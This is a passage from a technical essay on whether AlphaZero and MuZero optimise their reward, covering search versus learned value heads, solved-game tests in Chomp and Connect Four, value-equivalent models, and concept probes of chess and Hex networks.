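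Turner replied that AlphaZero is no exception. In his view, training an evaluator on a reward and then running a search on its outputs does not show that the combined system aims at the reward. The system might aim at something that correlated with reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces, "or something stranger". He would agree with Branwen if most of the optimisation came from searching directly on the reward.

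Branwen argues that the network is only a cache, a store of approximate answers that saves the search from working them out again. If the search runs long enough, it covers the complete game tree, every line ends in a true result, and the network's errors no longer affect the outcome. Adding a cache to a function does not change what it computes. Branwen also says that the value estimates come from the reward, and that the system corrects them as it searches and trains. As evidence, Branwen points to Go and chess programs that, when ahead, sacrifice territory or pieces (the proxy) to make the win (the reward) safer.

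Branwen is right about unlimited search, which converges on the minimax value whatever the network outputs. Such a search meets Turner's own condition, because all its optimisation is directed at the reward.

Unlimited search would lead to the same play with any value head. If an engineer reversed the sign of AlphaZero's value head, so that it rated lost positions highly, the program would still play perfectly with unlimited search. With a realistic number of simulations, it would play towards defeat from the first move and recover only when the search could reach the end of the game. How the program plays with unlimited search is therefore no evidence of what its particular value head contains, yet a search that covers only a tiny part of the tree depends almost entirely on that content.

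The comparison with a cache fails at the same point, because a cache returns answers that the full computation has already produced, and AlphaZero has never searched a middlegame position to the end. Its value head learned from the results of games between imperfect players, and it outputs a number for every position, including those unlike any it trained on.

At realistic search sizes, some evidence still favours Branwen. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the later journal paper on AlphaZero by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, follows one search from a hundred to a million simulations in a game against Stockfish. AlphaZero considers pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually plays another pawn to d5, so the extra search affects which move it chooses. The material sacrifices are also good evidence, since a value head that counted pieces would score them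 poorly. They show that the value head tracks winning better than it tracks material, but the same would be true of many other functions.

The journal paper also bears on Turner's question of where the optimisation comes from. AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. A search that small is strong because the network's outputs are good. More search does make AlphaZero much stronger, but before the endgame nearly all of that search is over learned estimates, which by Turner's standard does not count as optimising the reward directly. Close to a mate, the search can reach the game's actual result, which does count by the same standard, so whether AlphaZero "optimises the reward" can change during a single game.

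Part of the disagreement is about words. Turner lists winning among the things that merely accompanied reward, but in chess the rules give +1 only for winning, so no ordinary game can separate the two, though a change to the program could. Suppose an engineer edits the rules code to score stalemate, normally a draw, as +1 for the side that delivers it, and leaves the network unchanged. From the first game, the search would score any stalemate it reached as a win for that side. Until it was trained further, the value head would still forecast results on the old scale, and in the opening the program would still steer towards positions that are good for checkmate.

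This fits a third view, from a commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, that AlphaGo-style programs combine a component that maximises reward directly with learned heuristics that guide it. The heuristics are *amortised*, meaning that training distils the results of many past searches into a quick guess. Turner agreed with several of the commenter's points. The description doesn't specify how much each component contributes to a given move, and Turner and Branwen disagree about that.

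### AlphaZero in solved games

Branwen's argument also involves the limit of training. If self-play keeps correcting the value head, its forecasts might eventually match perfect play, even though no search ever covers the whole tree. Researchers can test this in solved games, because a solver can check every move.

Kong and colleagues published such a test in July 2026, using Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular board, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left square loses. Both games have *sparse* rewards, which come only at the end. For Chomp, the solver gives each position a *Grundy number*, the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that does not belong to any position reachable in one move. The player to move is in a losing position exactly when the number is zero, so a winning move leaves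 the opponent in a position numbered zero.

The researchers trained a standard AlphaZero-style program and two variants. One variant, tested only on Chomp, received the three most recent positions as input instead of one. The other had an extra loss term that pushed the policy head towards the solver's best moves, but its search and value target were unchanged. Each program played 60 complete games against itself at each board size of each game, and the researchers also tested it on a few dozen positions reached by random moves. The table gives the share of moves that matched the solver's choice, in positions where the solver had one.

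| Test | Standard | Three positions as input | Extra training on solver's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10, complete games | 60.9% | 48.3% | 94.8% |
| Chomp 10×11, complete games | 47.4% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Connect Four, complete games | 78.5% | not tested | 84.9% |
| Chomp 9×10, random positions | 50.0% | 17.6% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, random positions | 40.0% | 28.6% | 82.9% |
| Connect Four, random positions | 58.9% | not tested | 76.8% |

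The standard program made at least one mistake in every one of its 180 games. On the two Chomp boards in the table, its first move was always wrong. On square boards, however, it won the printed 9×9 and 10×10 games without a mistake. The first player can win on a square board simply by taking the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Rectangular boards have no such shortcut, and the program did not find another winning strategy for them.

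The Connect Four figures somewhat understate how well AlphaZero does at the task it was trained on. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, but AlphaZero's z is +1 for any win and −1 for any loss. Of the eight mistakes in the printed game, five changed the result under best play, for instance from a win to a draw. The other three changed only how soon the game would end, which matters for the solver's goal but not for AlphaZero's. Chomp's solver does not grade wins by speed, so the Chomp figures don't have this problem.

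These games also show how a value target can go wrong. In Connect Four, the standard program reached 814 positions that were lost for the player to move, but that player still won from 117 of them because the opponent failed to take advantage. AlphaZero's training would label each of those 117 positions +1, although the exact value is −1. Even if all the other games ended in a loss, the average label across the 814 positions would be −0.71. A value head that output −0.71 for such positions would accurately forecast these players' results but misjudge the positions under best play. In Chomp, the share of lost positions that the player went on to win was smaller, at 3.1% on the 9×10 board and 4.3% on the 10×11 board.

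Kong and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind compound, because the network learns from games its earlier versions played, and an early mistake leads every later position in the game away from best play. Their figures support this only in part. On the 9×10 Chomp board, the program with extra training matched the solver far more often than the standard program did, but players also won from lost positions more often, in 14% of cases. They also scored moves rather than the value head's outputs, so a wrong move could come from either head or from the search.

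The extra training turned a program that erred on its first move into one that played 60 perfect games on the larger board, without changing what counted as success. This improvement is consistent with the standard program having had the right goal and lacked only knowledge, but also with its having had an odd goal. The added term trains the policy head to copy the solver, and a program with either goal would play better if its policy head put winning moves first. Copying also has limits, since the program with the perfect record on the larger board chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions, which its own perfect games might never have reached.

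The study is suggestive at best as a test of Branwen's argument about training. The Chomp programs trained on 7,000 self-play games and the Connect Four programs on 14,000, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess. Longer training might have closed much of the gap. The researchers evaluated only the final version of each program, so the match rates cannot show whether play was still improving when training stopped.

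## What MuZero learns in place of the rules

MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the rules, so its search has more sources of error than AlphaZero's. The value head may estimate a state's value incorrectly, the model may give it the wrong state to evaluate, and in Atari the predicted rewards may also be wrong.

### Three functions

Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero from three functions and trained them together.

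- The *representation function*, h, turns what MuZero observes into a *latent state*, a large block of numbers. In chess it receives the last 100 board positions, compared with AlphaZero's eight, so that MuZero can predict draws correctly. In Atari it receives the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them.
- The *dynamics function*, g, takes a latent state and a move, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state.
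- The *prediction function*, f, takes a latent state and outputs move probabilities and a value. It contains the policy head and the value head.

In chess, the latent state has 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total. It is laid out like a board, but training only makes these numbers useful for predicting moves, values and rewards, so none of them has to represent a piece.

### One simulated move

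Suppose MuZero is playing White in the position from the Stockfish match, where it has 34 legal moves. The real game supplies the position and the list of legal moves. The representation function encodes the position as a latent state s⁰, the prediction function outputs the priors and a value, and the program sets the priors of illegal moves to zero. After that, the search doesn't use the rules.

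A simulation selects the pawn push to d5 with nearly the same formula AlphaZero uses. AlphaZero would then move the pawn on an internal board. MuZero instead feeds s⁰ and an encoding of the move into g, which outputs a new latent state, s¹. The prediction function then gives priors for Black's replies and a value for s¹, and the backup updates the running averages with this value.

The next simulation that follows d5 has to choose a reply for Black. AlphaZero would consider only legal replies, but MuZero's search can pick any move in the policy head's output, including one by a piece that is no longer on the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on the policy head to give illegal moves very low priors, since they never occur in the training games. If the search picks the pawn capture on d5, g turns s¹ and this move into s². No code removes White's pawn, so the value head's output for s²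 reflects the missing pawn only if training has shaped g to make that happen.

In Atari, the backup also includes the rewards predicted along the way. For a path of l moves, the total that reaches the root is

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γ^(l−1) r^l + γ^l v^l

where r¹ to r^l are the predicted rewards, v^l is the value of the leaf, and γ is a discount of 0.997 per step. If the three rewards on a path are 0, 10 and 0 and the leaf has a value of 200, G is about 208. All four numbers come from the network.

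Atari scores have no fixed range, so the search rescales its average values, setting the lowest in the tree to 0 and the highest to 1. A network that doubled all its predicted rewards and values would so choose the same actions. Because the absolute size of these outputs has no effect on play, any objective inferred from them should be based on how they compare with each other.

### What training compares

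MuZero trains on stored games. For a position at time t, h produces the first latent state, and g then runs through the next five moves that the players actually made. This is called *unrolling* the model. The loss adds up the errors at every step:

Σ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ] + λ‖θ‖²

where

- the sum runs over the starting position and the five unrolled steps;
- lʳ compares the real reward u with the predicted reward r;
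- lᵛ compares a value target z with the value head's output v;
- lᵖ compares the visit shares π from the search in the real game with the policy head's probabilities p;
- λ‖θ‖² is the penalty on large weights from AlphaZero's loss.

If the stored position is the one before the push to d5, the second unrolled step comes after Black's capture. Training compares the outputs for s² with the game's result and with the visit shares from MuZero's search of the real position. It does not compare s² itself with the real position, or with the latent state that h would produce from it. The dynamics function therefore learns that the pawn is gone only to the extent that this helps predict moves and results.

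In board games, the value target z is the final result, as in AlphaZero. In Atari, where a game can last half an hour, it combines ten real rewards with an estimate:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν₁₀

Here u₁ to u₁₀ are the next ten rewards, and ν₁₀ is the search's value estimate ten steps later. Training an estimate partly on another estimate is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose a game gives one point per step forever. The correct value is about 333 points, but the real rewards in the target contribute only about 10 of them, and the rest comes from ν₁₀. The Atari value head is therefore tied much less directly to real rewards than the chess value head, whose target contains no estimates.

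### How MuZero scores finished games

The MuZero paper's main text treats a win, draw or loss as a reward for the last move. Its appendix on training adds that MuZero omits the reward term from the loss function in board games. So in chess, the value head is the only output trained to predict who wins.

According to the appendix comparing the two programs, MuZero's value head scores even a checkmate, and the search can then continue with moves after the mate. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore train the network to treat the end of a game as an *absorbing state*, whose value should stay the same whatever move follows.

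More search in MuZero only adds more of the network's own outputs to the averages, so there is no basis for arguing that enough search makes the value head's errors irrelevant. If an engineer reversed the sign of the value head, MuZero would favor losing moves however long it searched.

Suppose the value head overrates a knight on f5, as in the earlier example, and White can either give checkmate or make a move that keeps the knight there. Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero might score the checkmate at 0.93 and the other move at 0.96, and more simulations would not necessarily reverse the order. The rules can still correct MuZero, but only through training on real games. If White chose the other move and lost, the result would lower the estimate in later training.

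MuZero learned a very good model of Go. When both programs had up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as the searches in training, MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero searched with the true rules. But in Atari, MuZero's average score improved only up to about 100 simulations per move and then declined slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models were less accurate.

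### Models that agree only on value

A model can be wrong about almost everything in its environment and still predict values correctly. Suppose a player starts in a hall and chooses one of four moves, each leading to a different room. Any second move ends the game and gives the player the points shown.

| First move | Real environment | Learned model | Points for the second move |
|---|---|---|---|
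| A | Kitchen, lamp on | Garden, lamp off | 10 |
| B | Garden, lamp on | Kitchen, lamp off | 10 |
| C | Cellar, lamp on | Attic, lamp off | 0 |
| D | Attic, lamp on | Cellar, lamp off | 0 |

The model gets every destination and the lamp wrong. But in both the model and the real environment, a player who chooses A or B gets 10 points, one who chooses C or D gets none, and one who chooses at random averages 5. Every policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment, so planning with the model works perfectly.

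Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this property a formal definition. It uses the *Bellman update*, which looks one step ahead. For a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, the update is

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s,a) + γ v(s′) ]

This update is the immediate reward plus the discounted number for the next state, averaged over the moves a that the policy makes in state s and the states s′ that follow. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

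In the example, the two versions agree if v is the true value, because the kitchen and the garden are both worth 10. They disagree if v is 1 for the kitchen and 0 for every other room, because move A then gives 1 in the real environment and 0 in the model. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions rules out more models, until only a perfect one can remain.

In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm and colleagues defined a looser version, which requires only that each policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment. The model of the house meets this requirement even when the set includes every policy. The researchers proved that the best policy in any model that meets it for all policies is also the best in the real environment. They also trained such models on a small grid of four rooms. One sampled model made many diagonal moves, which the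 real grid does not allow, but these errors balanced out and left the values correct.

This makes a plan hard to read, even for someone who can decode the latent states. If the player in the hall plans to play A, the decoded plan shows the garden, but the player will end up in the kitchen.

It also means that a new goal can break a model that worked well for the old one. Suppose the garden stops giving a reward, and an engineer updates the model's reward for the garden to match. The planner now picks B, which leads to the kitchen in the model but to the garden in the real environment, so the agent gets no reward.

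MuZero is trained to meet a weaker condition than the planning guarantee requires. The guarantee holds if the model gives correct values for all deterministic policies, which always make the same move in the same state. A game with ten states and four moves in each has more than a million such policies. Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues showed that a low MuZero loss limits the value error only for the policy that gathered the data. If the best policy is a different one, the model may underestimate its value and the planner may fail to find it. When the researchers also trained MuZero on the values of stored past policies, its performance improved slightly across 57 Atari games.

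Chance causes a further problem when the model itself is random. Suppose a move leads with equal probability to a position worth +1 or one worth −1. A model that reproduces these odds exactly draws its outcome independently of the real one, so the two disagree half the time. Each disagreement gives a squared error of 4, so the average is 2. A model that always predicts a position worth 0 has an average squared error of only 1, so the loss favours it over the exact model. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's type of loss has this bias towards too little variation when the model is random. Even with a perfect random model, the loss on simulated steps can teach the wrong values. In this example, it would pull the values of both positions towards 0. Voelcker and colleagues found that the loss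 does not have this flaw for deterministic models, which include MuZero's own dynamics function, but the result matters for versions of MuZero that model chance explicitly.

### Two latent states for one situation

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to look inside MuZero's latent space. It used MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a hilltop. The real state is easy to draw because it consists of only two numbers, position and velocity. The researchers trained MuZero with a latent state of four numbers and projected it into three dimensions.

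The latent space was a bent and stretched version of the real state space. On a plot of position against velocity, states with high and low values often lie side by side, although the car cannot pass directly from one to the other. MuZero's representation function placed these states far apart and grouped states that the car could easily move between. It recovered much of the real layout, although it was never trained to reproduce position or velocity.

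De Vries and colleagues then computed latent states for one successful drive in two ways. They applied the representation function to every real state, and separately applied it only to the first state and let the dynamics function predict the rest. The two paths went through completely different regions of the latent space, although they should describe the same drive. The researchers saw this repeatedly, and attribute it to the loss having no term to keep the paths together.

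The value head receives both latent states encoded from real positions and latent states predicted by the dynamics function. During a search, every state after the root is predicted. A test of the value head only on real positions could therefore miss errors that affect the search, and so could a probe trained only on encoded positions.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in theory in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*. They proved that, in a standard control problem with linear dynamics, random noise and quadratic costs, a MuZero-style method can learn a nearly optimal controller from a finite amount of data. But rotating the latent state can leave the cost unchanged. If the cost is the squared length of a two-number latent state, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a cost of 25, so a model trained to predict costs could use either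 for the same situation. Tian and colleagues warn that learning from one-step predictions may not give consistent coordinates, and suggest predicting several steps or aligning the coordinates separately. De Vries and colleagues trained their MountainCar agents on three-step sequences, so predicting several steps may not be enough in practice.

De Vries and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds a penalty for the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoded one, and the other trains an extra network to reconstruct the real state from the predicted latent state. Both sped up learning in MountainCar, especially the distance penalty, although plain MuZero eventually performed just as well. Neither helped in CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart.

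The models were useful despite the mismatch. All the MountainCar agents still solved the task when they could see the real state only once every ten steps. One agent trained with the distance penalty could go 200 steps between observations. These results come from single runs with very small networks, but they fit the idea that a model can support good decisions without keeping its latent states consistent.

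### Accuracy away from familiar play

Value equivalence is the goal of MuZero's training, and He and colleagues measured how closely MuZero achieves it. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing task) without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. To test the model without the value head, they compared the rewards it predicted for a given sequence of actions with those the real environment gave.

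Even for the policy that had gathered the training data, the models were accurate only over short sequences. Errors were close to zero for the first steps and grew steadily up to the longest sequences, which had ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The models had trained on sequences of these lengths, so they were not fully value equivalent even on their training task.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This held in all three games and at different stages of training.

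Many unlikely sequences are ones no sensible player would choose, so He and colleagues also tested models on policies that the same agent had at other points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits planning, because a search will not select a better way to play if the model wrongly predicts that it scores badly. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

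To see how this affects planning, the researchers replaced the value head in the search with random play inside the model. They ran the search with the learned model and with the real environment, testing each with MuZero's priors and with equal priors for all actions.

| Game | Learned model, equal priors | Learned model, MuZero's priors |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Some success, far below the real environment | Better than the policy head alone |
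| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy head alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy head alone |

Given more simulations, a search with equal priors largely caught up with one using MuZero's priors when both used the real environment, but the gap closed much more slowly with the learned model. In Cart Pole, the priors mattered because they kept the search closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model's errors were smaller on the paths it examined.

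The policy head thus has an extra role in MuZero, which is to steer the search away from moves whose consequences the model may predict wrongly. These are often the moves with low priors. AlphaZero's policy head doesn't need to do this, because the search uses the actual rules, which give the correct consequences of even an unlikely move.

The complete agents, with their value heads, did play much better with search than without it in all three games. In Breakout, that advantage probably depended on the value head, since search without the value head did no better than the policy head. He and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model may mainly give the network a more powerful way to represent values and policies, rather than a simulator for discovering new ways to play. They did not test board games, where the results of Schrittwieser and colleagues indicate a much better model.

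### Decoded search trees

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small MuZero models on two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (in which the first player to place five stones in a row wins), and on three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each model had a *decoder*, an extra network that turns a latent state back into a board or screen image.

In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for positions from recent games and stayed clear over the first few unrolled steps, but were blurry by step 20. The Atari images were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing even before any unrolling. The latent state may still have encoded the ball, because leaving out something so small barely increases a decoder's error.

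The decoder also affects the latent states it is used to examine, because Guei and colleagues trained it together with the rest of the network, which rewarded latent states that were easy to decode. When they reduced the decoder's weight in the loss for Go, stones appeared in the wrong places in the decoded boards, but playing strength showed no clear trend. An ordinary MuZero model, which has no decoder, may therefore represent the board less completely and play just as well.

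A search that runs without the rules can reach impossible positions. In one decoded Gomoku tree, some branches place a stone on an occupied point, and others continue after Black has won. In one branch, White also completes five in a row after Black's win, and the value head still rates the position in Black's favour. The decoded boards for these impossible positions are blurry.

In a test over 500 games, the model continued for 100 steps past the end, and its values stayed accurate for about ten steps. Training on absorbing states therefore works reasonably well, and near the end of a Gomoku game MuZero's search gets scores close to the true result. These scores are still less reliable than AlphaZero's exact results, because MuZero's search can keep moving further past the end, which happens more often in large trees.

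Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well despite its faulty model because the search averages many values. In Go, the values of unrolled states were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averages over 15 or 30 steps were more accurate than single values. In Pong, averaging made no difference, apparently because the errors tended to be in the same direction. In their mathematical argument for why search still finds the best move, the researchers assume that the average error shrinks towards zero. The Pong result does not support this assumption.

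Their measurement also leaves out the value head's error on real positions, because it compares the head's outputs on unrolled latent states with its outputs on encoded real positions, not with the results of games. It can therefore show that averaging cancels errors from the dynamics function, but no more than that. If the head overrated a certain pattern of stones by the same amount in both cases, the measured error would be zero.

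More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had a near-perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once searches reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suspect that the model's errors accumulate in large trees. The selection formula may add to the problem, because it gives the priors less weight as the number of simulations grows. A long search can then more easily follow high predicted scores into unfamiliar play, where He and colleagues found the largest errors.

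## Which human chess and Hex concepts the network encodes

A decoder can show which pieces a network encodes, but not which features of a position raise or lower the value head's output. Chess players judge positions by features such as material, mobility and king safety, so one way to study AlphaZero is to check whether its network encodes them.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), co-written by former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, covers 209 concepts in this way. The 2022 journal version, which has the same title, repeats part of the analysis on three training runs. Both versions fit simple formulas in two opposite directions.

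| | Concept regression | Value regression |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the formula | Activations of one layer | Concept scores of a position |
| What the formula predicts | One concept | The value head's output |
| Main result | Accuracy on new positions | Weight of each concept |
| What a good fit shows | The layer holds the concept in an easily readable form | The value head's output rises and falls with the concepts |

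### How the probes work

AlphaZero's chess network passes a position through 20 layers, and its two heads receive only the output of the last one. Each layer outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 *activations*. Each layer adds its calculation to the previous layer's output, so information can also pass through unchanged.

The probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, w·z + b, where z is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant. Training picks the weights that minimise

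average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

where c is the true score of the concept and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. (For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the sum into a probability.) The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe *sparse*, so it can use only a small part of the layer. McGrath and colleagues wanted a weak probe because a more powerful one might work out the concept by itself, even if the network had not.

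Ninety-three of the concepts come from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero beat in 2017. They include its scores for material, mobility, king safety and threats, as well as its total score. The researchers wrote the other 116. One of these is whether a side can capture the enemy queen. They drew positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. For concepts with a numerical score, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others.

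They repeated this for every layer and for many checkpoints (copies of the network saved during a training run of a million steps). The positions stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the network. But human games contain few of the strange positions that a search visits, and the probes might be less accurate on those.

For numerical concepts, the accuracy measure is r², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the average, and is 1 for a perfect probe. Suppose four positions have mobility scores of −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the probe outputs −1, 0, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 8 for guessing the average, 0, and to 2 for the probe, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

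The network's layers can make information about a position easier to read, but they cannot add information that the input lacks, because they compute everything from that input. A weighted sum over the raw input can count White's pawns, but it cannot determine whether a rook on d1 attacks a queen on d8, because that depends on whether all the squares between them are empty. If a probe fails on the input and succeeds on layer six, the layers in between have put the information into a form the probe can read.

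McGrath and colleagues used three controls to check this interpretation. Probes on the raw input show what is readable before any processing. Probes on an untrained network show how much of the score comes merely from representing the position with more numbers, since the input has 7,616 and each layer has 16,384. For the third control, they replaced the concept with a random number for each position. These probes scored zero at every layer and checkpoint, so the method does not find patterns where none exist.

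### What the probes found

Stockfish's total score was surprisingly easy to predict, with r² above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 training steps onwards. The r² was very low early in training, started to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at around 128,000. Many other concepts became readable from about 32,000 steps. A second training run from different random weights gave very similar results.

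With an r² of 0.75, the probe's typical error is half as large as the spread of Stockfish's scores. If those scores typically varied by two pawns, the probe would be off by about one. Even a perfect probe would show only that the layer contains Stockfish's evaluation, possibly among many others. AlphaZero is the stronger player, so the parts of its evaluation that differ from Stockfish's are at least as interesting as the parts that match.

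McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself computes at least one move ahead instead of leaving all lookahead to the search. One of their custom concepts is whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were the opponent's turn. Probes predicted this with high accuracy, which rose throughout the network. Computing one move ahead is far less than the second search inside the network that Byrnes and the other commenter debated.

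Part of the gradual rise occurs because each layer combines numbers only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to work out that a bishop attacks a piece on the far side of the board. Early layers can register a threat to the queen from a nearby piece, and later layers can register one from further away.

### What the probes missed

Some concepts had low accuracy everywhere, such as the number of a player's own pawns on the same colour of square as their only bishop. Chess teachers warn that these pawns obstruct the bishop. For a few concepts, accuracy stayed near zero in every layer throughout training. Many of the failures involve pawns, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparse probe is the cause. A position usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece, so the probe may need weights on more squares than the sparsity penalty allows. Low accuracy is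 therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

For other concepts, accuracy in well-trained networks peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. These were Stockfish's scores for threats, material and *imbalance* (which rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops). The network may use the information for an intermediate step and discard it, or it may store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Stockfish's material score adjusts the value of pieces to the position. A simpler count gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and the difference between the two sides on this count became more predictable in deeper layers. This fits an earlier observation from AlphaZero's games that AlphaZero weighs material differently from Stockfish.

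The probes' most informative errors were in individual positions. McGrath and colleagues examined the layer-ten probe for Stockfish's total score on the 0.05% of test positions where its error was largest, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White can take Black's queen.

The extreme case is a position halfway through an exchange of queens, where Black has just captured White's queen and White is about to recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function scores White as a queen down. This is harmless in a game, because Stockfish's search extends a line during an exchange before it applies the function. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, and a simulation can stop at a leaf in the middle of the exchange, so its network has to take the recapture into account. The probe's "error" in these positions is a real difference between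 the two programs, and AlphaZero's network arguably evaluates them better.

This example comes from the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint the researchers examined, and they did not adjust the cutoff. They still expect such cases to be exceptions and most errors to be plain failures of the probe.

Accuracy for most concepts rose early in the network and then levelled off or fell. The journal version concludes that these human concepts mainly describe the earlier layers, so the calculations closest to the value head remain the least understood. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) looks for concepts without human labels.

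### Predicting the value head from concepts

The value regression leaves the layers out and compares concepts directly with the value head's output:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are a position's concept scores, and tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, as the value head does. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that brought v̂ as close as possible to the value head's output, and refitted them for each checkpoint.

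The first five concepts were the differences between the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 training steps, the ratios of their weights had settled close to those in beginners' books. The forum post *ASoT natural abstractions and AlphaZero* summarizes them as 9-5-3-3-1 for queen, rook, bishop, knight and pawn. With these ratios and a pawn weight of 0.2, for example, an extra pawn would give a predicted value of tanh(0.2) = 0.20, and an extra queen would give tanh(1.8) = 0.95.

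Next they used six of Stockfish's scores, each divided by its standard deviation to make their weights comparable. Material came first, but the two versions of the paper differ on exactly when, partly because the journal version reports when a weight becomes statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Concept | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Begins to matter at 16,000 steps | Distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps |
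| King safety, threats, mobility | 32,000 steps and later | Distinguishable from zero only past 8,000 steps, with a large rise from 32,000 |
| Space | Late, with a low weight | Distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Small negative weight | Tiny weight at 32,000 steps, then about zero |

Kramnik saw a similar order in AlphaZero's games. Before he saw any of these results, he received random samples of games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, while the one from 32,000 steps, which won all 100 games between them, judged it soundly. He saw king safety as the main improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps. The version from 128,000 steps was better still at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material.

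McGrath and colleagues tested how well the concepts predict the value head's output on 30,000 positions that they had not used to fit the regression. Neither the 2021 paper nor the main text of the journal version gives the size of the error. This is the most important missing number for anyone who wants to know what the value head scores highly, because the regression weights do not show how accurate the predictions are.

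The pawn sacrifice on d5 shows why. With a pawn weight of 0.2, the piece counts predict −0.20 for White on move ten. If the value head's actual output is 0.3, the formula is off by 0.5 and has the wrong player ahead. A few such positions among thousands would hardly change the fitted weights. Many such positions would also hardly change them if the value head gave a large bonus for some pattern unrelated to material and equally common for both sides. The fitted piece values could therefore be 9-5-3-3-1 whether material accounted for nearly all of the output or less than half, and only the formula's error on new positions would distinguish these cases.

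Another weakness of the weights is that the concepts overlap. A player who is a rook ahead usually attacks more squares, and so scores higher on both material and mobility. The weight for mobility therefore depends on whether the formula also includes material. A large weight for mobility does not prove that the network calculates mobility and adds a bonus for it.

The two regressions can give very different results for the same concept, as they do for threats. In a well-trained network, probes predict Stockfish's threats score less and less accurately in the later layers, yet the score has a clear weight in predicting the value head's output. These findings are compatible because threats often decide games, so an accurate forecast of game outcomes will vary with them even if the last layers contain nothing that resembles Stockfish's formula.

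### Adding tests of behaviour in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with tests of how programs play Hex. In this game, two players take turns filling six-sided cells. Black wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom, and White by connecting left to right. Pieces never move, and a draw is impossible. The researchers studied AlphaZero-style programs that Andy Jones had trained on a 9×9 board, where another program, MoHex, plays perfectly. Black always wins with perfect play, and their main program, playing Black, beat MoHex in 92% of games.

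They tested nine patterns that Hex players learn. In the simplest, the *bridge*, two pieces of one colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other, and the pieces still connect. Six others also concern connections. The last two are about cells that a player should leave alone. A *dead* cell cannot affect the result whatever colour fills it, and a player effectively already owns a *captured* cell.

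For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and others with the same pieces scattered at random. As a stricter control than a random target, they trained a second probe on the same boards with every cell moved to a new place, using the same rearrangement for all boards. The rearranged boards contain exactly the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. The difference in accuracy between the two probes is the *selectivity*. If the probes were right on 95% of the real boards and 70% of the rearranged ones, only the 25-point difference would count as evidence that the network had learned something about Hex.

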